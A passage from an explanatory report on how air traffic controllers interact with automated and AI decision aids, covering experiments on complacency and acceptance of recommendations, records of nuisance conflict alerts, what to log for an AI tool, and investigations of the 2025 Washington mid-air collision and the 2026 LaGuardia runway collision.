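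The size of the effect is harder to carry over to today's air traffic control because the simulation represented Free Flight, a concept in which pilots choose their own heading, altitude and speed and have the main responsibility for separation. Controllers manage the flow of traffic and intervene only if separation falls below a certain value. A controller today usually knows why an aircraft is climbing, because they issued the clearance, and may notice a missed conflict more easily. But if an AI tool issued the clearances, the controller's position would be much closer to Free Flight.

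Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, also studied traffic in which some aircraft manoeuvred freely. With reliable automation, controllers detected conflicts better and sooner than they did manually. With imperfect automation, their performance on the main task fell significantly. Rovira and Parasuraman also compared automation that tended to miss conflicts with automation that tended to raise unneeded alerts. Controllers did only marginally worse with the miss-prone version.

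This is weak support for setting alert thresholds low and accepting more unneeded alerts. A simulator session also can't reproduce years of unneeded alerts in live operation, which may change how controllers respond.

The controllers in this experiment felt more confident about working without the automation when it was imperfect, so they had apparently noticed its faults. Yet neither their trust ratings nor their eye movements to the freely manoeuvring aircraft differed. A provider that asked controllers only how much they trusted a tool could therefore miss a drop in performance.

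Complacency also depends on what else the controller has to do. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, it occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. If a tool makes 30 recommendations an hour and each takes 20 seconds to check properly, checking them all takes ten minutes of every hour, which a busy controller may not have. Limiting the traffic or the number of recommendations might leave enough time for the checks, but telling the controller to be more vigilant won't.

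### Losing and regaining awareness

When automation fails, people who have relied on it can be less able to do the task by hand than people who have been doing it manually all along. *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness* calls this the out-of-the-loop performance problem and attributes it mainly to a loss of situation awareness. Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues (2022) illustrate the three levels of situation awareness in *Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness* with a controller who perceives that two aircraft are at the same altitude, understands that their routes cross, and projects when and where they will lose separation. After a takeover, the controller can read the altitudes immediately, but understanding and projection may take much longer.

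Samardžić and colleagues cite an experiment by Jipp and Ackerman (2016) in which a high level of automation improved performance but worsened situation awareness. This could mislead a provider that introduced such a tool, because its figures for traffic handled would improve, while the loss of awareness might show only when the tool stopped working.

Just watching traffic may have a similar effect. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* summarises an earlier experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman that found negative effects of passive monitoring. The controllers in that experiment were not used to unstructured airspace, so the effects might shrink with practice. Detection is only the first part of override time, so detection times from these experiments are a lower limit on it.

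Samardžić and colleagues investigated whether software could detect that a controller was losing awareness. Controllers handled simulated traffic with unusual events, and the researchers later compared what the controllers had noticed with the output of a program. The program used a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the relationships between them, along with rules for the controllers' monitoring tasks. It identified every case of degraded awareness in this comparison.

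The program followed rules written by people, not learned from data. The researchers compared only selected tasks, using recordings, so the comparison does not show whether the program's warnings would have helped a busy controller at the time or given the controller one more thing to check.

### Getting the controller to notice

Alert format can affect how soon a controller notices a problem. In *Integrated Automation Enhances Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection Performance Under Free Flight*, Parasuraman and Metzger (2005) compared visual alerts alone with alerts that used more than one sense. They expected the combined alerts to lead to earlier detection in heavy traffic, because sending messages by data link draws the controller's eyes away from the radar. They also expected a benefit from a visual aid that made the conflict prediction clearer and reduced the need to search the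 display.

Their reasoning suggests that the best format depends on how the controller communicates. A sound should help a controller who is typing data-link messages, because typing occupies the eyes but not the ears, whereas it competes with speech when the controller is talking to pilots by radio. A control centre that replaces voice with data link while introducing an AI tool should therefore test its alert sounds again.

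Controllers can miss even a visible alert. *Vigilant Air Traffic Control* describes machine-learning models that use eye-tracking data to recognise whether a controller has detected a visual warning. The best of seven models was right 74% of the time at distinguishing correct detection from three kinds of failure. A system could use such a model to repeat a warning that the controller seems to have missed. But an error rate of about one in four is far too high to justify removing a warning because a model classifies it as seen.

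### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment on rejecting good advice. Westin, Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst tested whether controllers would accept automation that solved conflicts exactly as they did themselves. No real system could guarantee such a match, so the researchers recorded each controller's solutions and later presented them to the same controller as automated recommendations.

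The 16 participants came from the Shannon control centre in Ireland. Twelve worked en-route positions, three were en-route trainees near the end of their on-the-job training, and one worked in the tower. They had an average of two and a half years of experience. In the first session they solved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios. Each scenario had one designed conflict between two aircraft, with other traffic added as a distraction. The researchers repeated each scenario at different rotations, with new names for the entry and exit points, so that participants would not recognise it.

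In the second session, the display recommended a solution to each designed conflict, and the controller could accept it or choose another. Half of the recommendations replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and half were a colleague's different but workable one. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more strongly and responded to them faster, but they still rejected their own about 25% of the time.

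No algorithm produced the advice, and all of it would have solved the conflict. The experiment therefore tested whether controllers reject good advice, but could not test whether they follow bad advice. A 25% rejection rate does not mean that controllers made unsafe choices 25% of the time, because a controller who declines one safe turn may choose another that is equally safe, although finding it takes time and attention.

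The simulation ran at four times real speed, so its response times don't apply directly to a time budget for live traffic. All aircraft stayed at one altitude, and controllers could change only heading and speed, so the experiment can't show how they would treat a recommended climb or descent.

The researchers also varied the automation's authority. In some runs the system needed the controller's consent to act, and in others it acted unless the controller objected, much like the fifth and sixth steps on the National Research Council's scale. They merged these conditions in the analysis, so the results don't show whether a system that acts by default leads controllers to let more recommendations through. A provider would need to know this before giving an AI tool that authority.

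### Why people turn down their own advice

One possible explanation is that controllers don't always solve the same conflict in the same way. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, tested this with 14 Swedish participants, nine of whom were trainees. Each solved the same conflict four times, with two aircraft crossing at right angles. Six participants acted on the same single aircraft every time, but four of them chose one aircraft and two chose the other. Seven consistently turned an aircraft to the right. Only three were consistent in both the aircraft and the direction.

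Westin's thesis combines these results with data from the Irish controllers. People were consistent in their broad strategy, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of the other or behind it, but not in details such as the exact heading. Someone who chooses the same solution three times out of four could reject a replay of it the fourth time without any prejudice against automation. Inconsistency could therefore account for much of the 25% rejection rate, though this doesn't prove that it did.

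Westin and colleagues also tested whether controllers distrusted the advice because they thought it came from a machine. In some runs they told five experienced controllers that the recommendations came from a human colleague, and in others that they came from automation. In questionnaires the controllers slightly preferred the human source, but their behaviour in the simulator showed no such preference. The researchers lost part of one controller's data, so most of these results rest on four people, a sample small enough that the study could easily miss a moderate bias.

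Because controllers respond better to familiar solutions, a supplier might be tempted to train an AI tool to imitate each controller. Westin warns that personalised systems can influence acceptance and trust independently of how well they perform. The tool's mistakes might be particularly hard to catch if they resembled what the controller would do. The tool would also provide a poor second opinion, since it could miss the same problems as the controller.

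### What an explanation should change

Westin and colleagues also tested whether a clearer display would make recommendations more acceptable. The nine trainees used two versions of a diagram drawn around the selected aircraft, in which coloured zones marked the manoeuvres that would lead to a conflict. The simpler version showed the zones only for the aircraft's current speed, and the trainee had to scroll to see them for other speeds. The richer version showed the zones for all possible speeds at once, as triangles that also showed where the other aircraft were.

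The trainees understood the richer display better, but it had little effect on whether they accepted the advice. It did lead them to solve conflicts with speed changes more often, alone or together with a turn. The researchers had recorded each trainee's "own" solutions on the simpler display, so a trainee using the richer display may no longer have chosen them. An explanation can therefore lead someone to reject a sound recommendation by showing them a solution they like better.

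These trainees never had to reject a dangerous recommendation. The researchers had told them that every recommendation would solve the conflict, though not always in the best way. This kind of experiment can show whether an explanation increases acceptance, but not whether it helps people find errors.

Acceptance alone is a poor measure, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 960 are sound and 40 are wrong. One explanation makes every recommendation more convincing, while another helps the controller tell sound recommendations from wrong ones.

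| | Sound recommendations rejected | Wrong recommendations followed | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 240 | 12 | 73.2% |
| Explanation that makes everything more convincing | 96 | 20 | 88.4% |
| Explanation that helps to reveal errors | 96 | 4 | 86.8% |

The convincing explanation leads controllers to follow five times as many wrong recommendations as the revealing one, but a supplier that measured only acceptance would still choose it. Westin and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-designed explanations unintentionally hid the automation's errors. A fair test of an explanation therefore has to include wrong recommendations and count how many of them people accept.

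A displayed confidence figure needs the same test. It should make controllers slower to accept wrong recommendations without making them much slower to accept sound ones. If the figure is often high when the recommendation is wrong, it could instead lead controllers to accept wrong recommendations faster. Westin and colleagues varied the supposed source of the advice and the design of the display, but not a stated level of confidence.

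More recent evidence comes from Project Bluebird, the British research project behind the digital model of UK airspace. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two software agents, neither of them machine-learned, control a simulated sector. Hawk follows rules and plans no further than the next clearance, while Falcon calculates the best plan for an aircraft together with all the aircraft that affect it.

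The display highlighted the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision and listed its recent clearances. For Falcon, it also drew the planned paths. This helped controllers find specific faults. In one case, Hawk treated a faster aircraft as a risk to the one ahead of it, but the speed difference was only 12 knots, which a controller called "basically nothing". At that rate, a ten-mile gap would take 25 minutes to shrink to five miles. Controllers could see from the highlighted aircraft that Hawk was too cautious, and why.

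The controllers still couldn't explain other faults. Hawk, for example, kept giving headings to one aircraft that they would already have returned to its own navigation. They found Falcon's complete plans useful but harder to interpret, because the display showed so much at once. Procter and colleagues conclude that transparency helps controllers judge whether an agent deserves trust, but doesn't guarantee that they will trust it. The controllers often judged that these agents fell short of good controlling.

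This is encouraging but preliminary evidence that explanations can help people reject faulty recommendations. The controllers were observing, not managing the sector, so they had more time to study the display than they would at work. Most of the faults they discussed were inefficient or overcautious decisions. Spotting an unnecessary heading instruction while observing is easier than stopping a dangerous climb during a radio exchange.

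A machine-learned agent's recommendations may also be harder to explain in a comparable way. Hawk's rules directly determine which aircraft it highlights. For a neural network, separate software might have to estimate which aircraft influenced the output, and that estimate could be wrong. Controllers would then need to know how far to rely on the explanation as well as the recommendation.

### From the simulator to the control room

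When controllers rarely fail to notice a problem, a small experiment can record no failures even if the true failure rate is higher than any control centre would tolerate. Suppose 16 controllers each face one dangerous recommendation and all of them reject it. At the 95% confidence level, the true share of controllers who would accept it could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or about 17%. With four controllers, the limit is about 53%.

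Researchers can get more data by making the automation fail more often, but this changes what they are measuring. If a tool makes 30 recommendations an hour and one in 1,000 is dangerous, an hour in the simulator has only about a 3% chance of including a dangerous one. Waiting for failures at this rate would take far too long. But if researchers insert several failures into each session, participants begin to expect them. One controller in Procter and colleagues' sessions described becoming more negative about an agent each time it failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft.

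Participants who expect failures probably check more carefully than controllers who have used a tool for months without trouble. Experiments with frequent failures may therefore underestimate automation bias and complacency in real operations. But participants may also perform worse than they would at work, because the displays are unfamiliar and a mistake in a simulator harms nobody.

Wickens and colleagues avoid part of this problem by studying the first failure after the automation has repeatedly worked correctly. Each participant can experience only one first failure, so the method needs many people. Controllers are scarce, and researchers often rely on trainees or students. Trainees may be a reasonable substitute when testing whether a display is readable, but they have less experience for judging whether a recommendation makes sense.

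Experiments could also show how to prepare controllers for automation failures. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people on a simulated process-control system with an automated alarm and fault diagnosis. Some of them experienced missed faults during training, while others were only told that failures might occur. Before introducing an AI tool, a provider could make the same comparison by letting one group of controllers practise with a version that sometimes fails and only warning another group that it might.

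Such a test should include the rest of the control room. In the Irish experiment, each controller worked alone with a portable computer and an external screen. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a field study of British air traffic control based on observation and interviews, describes trust as depending on a wider system of people and working practices. A colleague at the next position might notice a bad clearance that the controller has accepted, or assume the controller and the tool have already checked it.

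## What records of working alert systems show

Recordings from working control centres show how controllers respond to alerts after years of unnecessary ones. The alert systems described here all use fixed rules rather than machine learning, so an AI tool might raise alerts at quite different rates.

### How often conflict alerts appear

The FAA requested a study of its alerts after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. The resulting study, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), used about a week of data from five en-route centres and 17 of the terminal facilities that control traffic around airports. The data contained 36,705 conflict alerts and 11,744 minimum safe altitude warnings.

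The en-route centres supplied data for only their two busiest hours of each day, when the average centre had about 220 conflict alerts an hour across all its sectors. The terminal facilities supplied data for whole days and averaged fewer than eight alerts an hour, but their totals for the week ranged from 24 in Burlington, Vermont, to 7,393 in Southern California. Alerts were much rarer in the upper airspace of Western Africa, where a system recorded 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, or about one a day, according to *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024). Counting rules may explain a little of the difference, since Allendoerfer and colleagues counted an alert that stopped and came back as two.

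### What controllers did about them

Transcribing radio calls is slow, so Allendoerfer and colleagues concentrated on the sectors and hours with the most alerts at each facility. They had usable recordings for 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings. Analysts listened to the five minutes before and after each one began and looked for any radio or telephone call made to deal with the situation.

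Controllers made such a call for 38% of the conflict alerts en route and 56% of those around airports. For altitude warnings, the figures were 9% and 39%. The FAA's database listed no operational errors (losses of separation caused by a controller) for any alert in the chosen hours.

Among the aircraft that got a response to a conflict alert, 91% received information or a warning about the other traffic, and only about a third received an instruction that could change their flight path. Telling a crew about nearby traffic has little downside, whereas a new heading may create another conflict.

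When a controller's first response came after the conflict alert, the median delay was 78 seconds for traffic information and 88 seconds for most control instructions. In the PASS study, which drew on reported incidents, the average was about ten seconds. The difference is probably because controllers in routine traffic wait to see how a situation develops. If a designer assumed that 30 seconds of silence meant the controller had missed the alert, and let an AI tool step in, the tool would interrupt many controllers who were deliberately waiting.

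### Why silence is hard to interpret

A controller who says nothing after an alert may have already dealt with the conflict, may have judged that it needs no action, or may not have noticed the alert. To narrow down the explanations, Allendoerfer and colleagues left out alerts when neither aircraft seemed to be on the controller's frequency at the time, because a neighbouring controller might have responded. They also looked for flights with special arrangements, such as military aircraft in reserved airspace, training flights and helicopters on agreed routes. These flights made up 52% of the aircraft in conflict alerts en route and 43% around airports.

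The researchers estimated that a controller's response needs at least 20 seconds to take effect. Yet 31% of en route conflict alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, and 36% of those around airports lasted 15 seconds or less. These alerts must have ended because the controller had acted before the alert began or because the situation resolved itself.

Controllers' silence after some alerts remained unexplained, and Allendoerfer and colleagues counted those alerts as nuisance alerts because no operational error followed. An alert that a controller overlooked would therefore count as a nuisance alert if the two aircraft happened to pass safely. The recordings also don't capture conversations between controllers sitting side by side.

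Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, instead used radar tracks for 497 conflict alerts at five facilities to work out whether a loss of separation was really coming, whether an aircraft visibly changed its path, how long the response took, and whether the aircraft lost separation. Distinguishing true alerts from false ones makes it easier to interpret a missing response, which is usually correct after a false alert but worrying after a true one. However, tracks show only manoeuvres. If a controller warned both crews about each other, the most common response in the FAA recordings, and neither changed course, the track would show no response. Combining tracks with voice recordings for the same alerts would remove much of this uncertainty.

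### How many alerts were unneeded

Published rates differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. Allendoerfer and colleagues first counted the conflict alerts that drew no response, which made up 62% of alerts en route and 44% around airports. They then added alerts for which the controller had started to respond beforehand. Among the aircraft that got a response, 67% got it before the alert. Applying that share to the alerts that drew a response brings the totals to about 87% en route and 81% around airports.

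*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), by the same researchers, gives only the lower figures. Those figures are easier to defend, because an alert about a real conflict may still help a controller who has already given an instruction, for example if the pilot doesn't follow it.

IFATCA's 2025 paper on deactivation cites the 67% as if controllers had acted early in two-thirds of all situations. As a share of all conflict alerts, the figure is closer to a quarter en route and three-eighths around airports. The difference matters when people use the figure to argue that controllers rarely need the alert.

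Wickens and colleagues classed 47% of the alerts they studied as false, meaning that no loss of separation was coming. Their figure therefore includes nuisance alerts as well as alerts caused by bad data. Tang uses "false" similarly in *Tactical Separation and Safety Alerting System for Terminal Airspace*. Tang replayed a day of traffic recorded at the Dallas–Fort Worth terminal facility in 2014 through a NASA prototype, and compared the predicted paths with those the aircraft flew. Of the 39 conflict alerts involving the area's two major airports, 33 were false. In 12 cases, the prototype predicted that an aircraft would fly straight across its final approach path, but the aircraft was about to turn onto that path. In another 14, it predicted that an aircraft would fly through an altitude restriction that the aircraft then obeyed.

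| Study | Conflict alerts examined | What counted as unneeded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allendoerfer and colleagues, en route | 231 | No response and no operational error | 62% |
| The same alerts | 231 | As above, or the controller had responded beforehand | 87% |
| Allendoerfer and colleagues, around airports | 376 | No response and no operational error | 44% |
| The same alerts | 376 | As above, or the controller had responded beforehand | 81% |
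| Wickens and colleagues, en route | 497 | No loss of separation was coming | 47% |
| Tang, around two major airports | 39 | No loss of separation was coming, or the flights were outside the controllers' alerting duty | 85% |

None of these percentages is a national average. The FAA sample came mostly from the worst hours in the worst sectors, and Tang's figure covers only one day, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points.

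### Whether false alerts make controllers slower

Allendoerfer and colleagues expected to find a "cry wolf" effect in air traffic control, where people who have seen many false alerts respond late, or not at all, to a true one, because studies of hospitals, driving and other settings had found it. They also cited research suggesting that people do better without an automated aid if it is right less than 70% of the time. The FAA's alerts appeared to be right far less often than that.

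Wickens and colleagues found that controllers at operational facilities with higher rates of false alerts did not fail to respond to true alerts more often, respond more slowly or have more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

This is more direct evidence than a hospital result, but it doesn't settle the question. If each of the five facilities contributes one average, the correlation between false alerts and slow responses has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected. The comparison also can't show how controllers would respond if there were almost no false alerts, unless one of the five facilities had such a system.

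The early responses suggest that unreliable alerts did little measurable harm because these controllers were finding conflicts themselves and used the alert mainly as a backup. If an AI tool took over the search for conflicts, controllers would depend more on its alerts, and years of false ones could then matter a good deal. Display design may matter too. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* warns of a cry-wolf effect where frequent false conflict alerts have the same sound as other alarms.

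### When providers switch the alerts off

Even if nuisance alerts don't slow individual controllers, they can lead providers to turn off the systems that protect against collisions and other hazards. IFATCA reports that some providers have deactivated their safety systems completely because of such alerts. It doesn't say how many, and its examples come from member associations, not from a survey, but at least one approach unit has switched off all its safety nets.

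Switching alerts off also distorts the evidence about cry-wolf effects. Researchers can study how controllers respond only where alerts are running, so their samples may leave out the systems that controllers found intolerable. Low alert counts can be misleading too. Tang found only nine conflict alerts involving Los Angeles International Airport in a full day of traffic, and suspected that someone had turned on options that suppress them.

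An accident investigation in the 1990s found that someone at an FAA facility had muted the speaker for altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. In one of the FAA recordings, a pilot asks why a published approach keeps setting off low-altitude alerts. The controller blames wrong values in a grid of minimum altitudes and doesn't know whether anyone will ever correct them. Correcting the grid would remove the cause of these alerts, while a louder alarm would make the problem worse.

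### Tests of better conflict alerts

SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2016) describes a European prototype designed to reduce unneeded alerts around airports. The prototype uses several possible paths for each aircraft, one straight and the others based on local traffic patterns. Engineers replayed radar recordings from the Lyon terminal area through it, and experts judged which alerts were useful. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the false alert rate was 15% lower than with the existing system, while the rate of genuine alerts and the warning times stayed the same.

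If the 15% is a relative reduction, 100 false alerts would become 85, which controllers might barely notice. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2015) adds that a single controller analysed the results offline. Another controller might have sorted the alerts differently, and no one in the test responded to them at a live display.

A second prototype, for en-route traffic in Italy, also used the level selected on the autopilot and the aircraft's rate of turn. SESAR reports up to 26% fewer unneeded alerts and longer warnings "when it mattered". Most of the benefit came from using the selected level. The 2016 report attributes the 26% to resolution advisories, but the passage is about conflict alerts.

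Tang's prototype adds published routes and altitude restrictions to its predictions, and Tang reports that it avoided the false alerts found at Dallas–Fort Worth. On the same day's traffic, it would have given 28 alerts involving the major airports if controllers had entered all the necessary altitudes. Eight of them were false, going by Tang's case-by-case account, a much smaller share than the earlier 33 out of 39. The paper's headline false-alert rate of 8% comes from a simulation in which staff deliberately created conflicts, which by itself lowers the share of false alerts. In that simulation, the prototype gave an average of 45 seconds' warning before a loss of separation, but less than ten seconds in a fifth of cases.

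Tang's hand-written rules and SESAR's explicit assumptions about flight paths cannot show how well a machine-learned detector would work. One could compare a learned and a rule-based system by replaying the same traffic through both, but recorded traffic includes the effects of controllers' interventions. Suppose two aircraft converge in each of 100 recorded cases, and the controller turns one of them away in 98. A detector trained to predict actual losses of separation would learn that such pairs are nearly always safe, and might give no alert just when the controller needs to act. A fair test would use days left out of the learned system's training data, and simulate what would have happened without the controller's instruction.

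### What the recordings leave out

A sample without any accidents provides little information about rare failures. The FAA researchers found no operational error among 1,573 conflict alerts, but at the 95% confidence level the true rate could still be as high as one in 525. At that rate, the alerts in the five en-route centres' busiest hours would include about 28 errors in a week. The researchers also sampled only alerts, so their data can't include conflicts that the system missed. Accident investigators can find such cases because they start from the outcome, as they did after the 2025 mid-air collision in Washington.

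The recordings also do not show what a controller was thinking. Allendoerfer and colleagues acknowledge that an alert one controller finds useless may be a necessary warning to another, depending on what each has already seen.

Showing that an alert prevented a collision is even harder. The best candidates in the FAA sample are three aircraft for which the controller's first response after the alert was an instruction clearly aimed at the conflict, typically within about four seconds. But the controller might have given the instruction anyway, or the aircraft might have passed safely without it. The researchers didn't try to work out what would have happened without the instructions, because that would have required a detailed review of every flight path.

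### What to log for an AI tool

A provider introducing an AI tool can avoid many of these gaps by deciding in advance what to record.

| What to log | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Every output shown, with the time, inputs and software version | How many outputs were there, and can engineers reproduce them? |
| Whether the controller accepted, changed, overrode or disregarded it, and when | Had the controller already acted? |
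| A short reason for an override, such as "military formation" | Did the controller judge the output unsuitable or miss it? |
| Later correctness of both accepted and overridden outputs | Are controllers rejecting the right ones? |
| Time left at override | Do overrides come early enough? |
| Conflicts in all traffic, including those the tool did not flag | What does the tool miss? |
| Periods when someone had inhibited alerts or switched off a function | Does a low alert count mean good performance or missing protection? |

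Some existing practices leave useful records. IFATCA reports that controllers at one provider in the Asia-Pacific region turn off the alarms for an aircraft after recording this in its label. Aveneau and colleagues recommend that providers monitor conflict alerts and TCAS events together. This would also show when bad advice from an AI tool had reached the last layer of protection.

A provider can calculate the time left at an override using the same time budget as for an alert. If a controller cancels a climb 70 seconds before the predicted loss of separation, and the radio call, pilot response and levelling off take 30 seconds, the time left is 40 seconds. The provider should look at the shortest times as well as the average, because an average of 40 seconds can include several overrides with almost no time left.

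The correctness of a rejected clearance is harder to establish, because the aircraft never flies it. Engineers have to simulate the clearance against the surrounding traffic, preferably with a prediction model other than the tool's own. The result is an estimate, and it is less certain if the controller also moved other aircraft.

The override rate alone can mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. In its first month, a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and controllers override 50. Later analysis finds that 15 recommendations were wrong, and controllers had caught ten of them. Six months later, controllers override only 20 in 1,000. The tool is now wrong ten times, but controllers catch only four of those errors. They therefore follow six wrong recommendations, up from five, even though the tool's accuracy and acceptance rate have both risen.

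Logging overrides can also change how controllers behave. Allendoerfer and colleagues found that controllers and supervisors worried about being blamed if they suppressed an alert and an error followed. If managers treat each override as a mark against the controller, controllers may accept doubtful recommendations to keep their records clean. A provider would get more reliable data by using the log to correct the tool and the procedures, and by showing controllers how their reports led to changes.

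## What accident investigations found

The five cases below, four accidents and one system failure, date from 1997 to 2026. AI caused none of them, and the alerts and flight-data systems involved all followed fixed rules. The cases are still relevant to AI tools because the protection failed at a different point between the software and the controller in each one, and an AI tool could fail at the same points.

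### Washington, 2025: an alert that looked like all the others

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States, reconstructs the last minutes to the second in its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

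One controller was handling both the airplanes and the helicopters, which used separate radio frequencies. He told the helicopter crew about the jet when it was 6.5 nautical miles away and was one of five airplanes approaching in the dark. The crew reported it in sight and asked for visual separation, in which pilots keep clear of another aircraft by eye. According to the NTSB, they had not positively identified the jet. Because of poor reception, they had also missed the word "circling", which meant that the jet was turning towards a different runway.

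| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter about the jet, then approves visual separation |
| 26 | The conflict alert starts in the tower |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight; at about the same time, the jet's TCAS announces "traffic" |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but a helicopter pilot presses the transmit switch and blocks the key words |
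| 15 | The helicopter crew again report an aircraft in sight, and the controller again approves visual separation |
| 7 | The conflict alert stops, and restarts only at the moment of collision |
| 1 | The jet's crew pull up |

The conflict alert uses three algorithms, one each for aircraft converging in straight lines, conflicts that involve a manoeuvre, and aircraft that are already close. Whichever one triggers the alert, the controller hears the same sound, sees the same flashing "CA" beside both aircraft, and has to work out how serious the conflict is. Alerts were common at this tower. Investigators found five activations in the last 18 minutes, and could hear the alarm behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the last half hour. Controllers said they often got alerts for aircraft on diverging paths.

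The tower's procedures probably contributed to this. FAA guidance sets no minimum distance between aircraft under visual separation, so a helicopter could pass very close to an airliner while everyone followed the rules. Software that measures only positions and speeds can't distinguish a pass like that from one in which the pilots are watching the wrong airplane.

The NTSB is concerned that frequent nuisance alerts desensitise controllers. The evidence that this happened here is mixed. The controller called the helicopter six seconds after the alert began, faster than the average of about ten seconds in the PASS study, although he first had to finish an exchange with another helicopter. But he asked a question when he should have issued a safety alert to both crews, and he accepted the answer. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026), a presentation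 by the investigator who led the NTSB's human-performance group, points to expectation as well as workload. Visual separation had worked many times before, so a controller would find it harder to notice that it was failing.

The NTSB expects showing severity to reduce controllers' mental load and help them react faster to the most critical alerts. In this accident, a faster reaction could have gained six seconds at most. A severity cue would have helped more if it had led the controller to give a warning instead of asking a question, but the investigation can't show whether it would have.

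The report's probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach, its failure to review the route and act on warnings, and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. It also includes the helicopter crew's ineffective use of visual separation, the tower team's loss of situation awareness under high workload, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors. The report lists the limits of the alerting systems on the two aircraft among the causes or contributing factors, but not the look of the tower's conflict alert.

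The jet's TCAS gave a traffic advisory, which alerts the crew to nearby traffic without telling them what to do. It did not give a resolution advisory because TCAS suppresses those below 900 feet during a descent to avoid nuisance alerts near the ground. In simulations of the accident, a newer system that could give resolution advisories down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90%.

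In another simulation, the jet had ADS-B In, which receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. Its crew would have heard a first alert 59 seconds before the collision, with the direction and distance of the traffic. The helicopter pilots carried tablets that could have alerted them 48 seconds before the collision. But the pilots were probably not looking at the tablets while flying low at night, and the sound didn't reach their helmets.

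### What the FAA and Congress have done since

Two of the 33 new recommendations to the FAA concern the controller's alert. In its letter of 17 February, the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to make conflict alerts "more salient and meaningful" according to the severity of the conflict (A-26-20) and to train controllers on the improved system (A-26-21). The change may not need new technology. An FAA manager told the NTSB's hearing that available software improvements could give each of the three algorithms its own colour or sound.

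Colouring alerts by algorithm would not fully meet the recommendation, though, because each algorithm detects a type of conflict, and a straight-line conflict can be mild or deadly. To show severity, the software would have to calculate something like the time left before the aircraft meet, as EUROCONTROL already suggests.

The NTSB published the FAA's replies on its website on 18 May 2026. The Air Current, a trade publication, reports that the FAA considered seven recommendations complete and planned to finish more than half by the end of 2027, but was vague about how it would carry out some of the rest. In September the NTSB rated 11 of the 33 replies unacceptable, as Shepardson (2026) reports in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*. The main dispute in that article is over ADS-B In, which the FAA had not agreed to make mandatory. The article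 doesn't give the ratings for the two conflict-alert recommendations.

The FAA acted sooner on the airspace, removing the section of the helicopter route near the accident site in March 2025. By May 2026 it had also stopped controllers from using visual separation between helicopters and airplanes near congested airports, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026), a reprint of an AeroTime article. Controllers there must now use radar to keep the aircraft a set distance apart. This could also make conflict alerts more meaningful, because fewer aircraft will pass close to each other in normal operations. According to the same article, a US National Academies review in November 2026 found that some weaknesses in the safety system persist.

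Congress has concentrated on equipment in the cockpit. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act unanimously in December 2025, but the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House under fast-track rules. The House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, in April 2026 by 396 votes to 10. The NTSB had criticised an earlier version of that bill for not fully implementing the agency's recommendation on low-altitude resolution advisories.

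In November 2026, negotiators from both chambers of Congress agreed on the civilian provisions, including ADS-B In, but were still negotiating the military ones (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* reports that lawmakers want the compromise to address all 50 of the NTSB's recommendations, which would include the two on conflict alerts. The agreement requires no changes until Congress passes it, which Senator Ted Cruz believed could happen before the end of the year.

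### LaGuardia, 2026: no alert because there was no reliable track

On the night of 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck that was crossing the runway. Both pilots died and dozens of people were injured. Controllers received no alert before the collision. The NTSB's findings are preliminary and may change.

AVweb's *NTSB Prelim* gives the clock times. At 11:37:04 p.m. the local controller cleared the truck and the vehicles behind it to cross, when the jet was about 130 feet above the ground. He had cleared the jet to land on the same runway two minutes earlier. Eight seconds after clearing the truck he told it to stop, and eight seconds after that he repeated the call. CNN's *Firefighter heard ‘stop stop stop’ before deadly LaGuardia collision* puts the impact four seconds after the last call, so the whole sequence took about 20 seconds.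 (Accounts of the preliminary report differ slightly on the timing of the calls and the jet's distance from the runway.)

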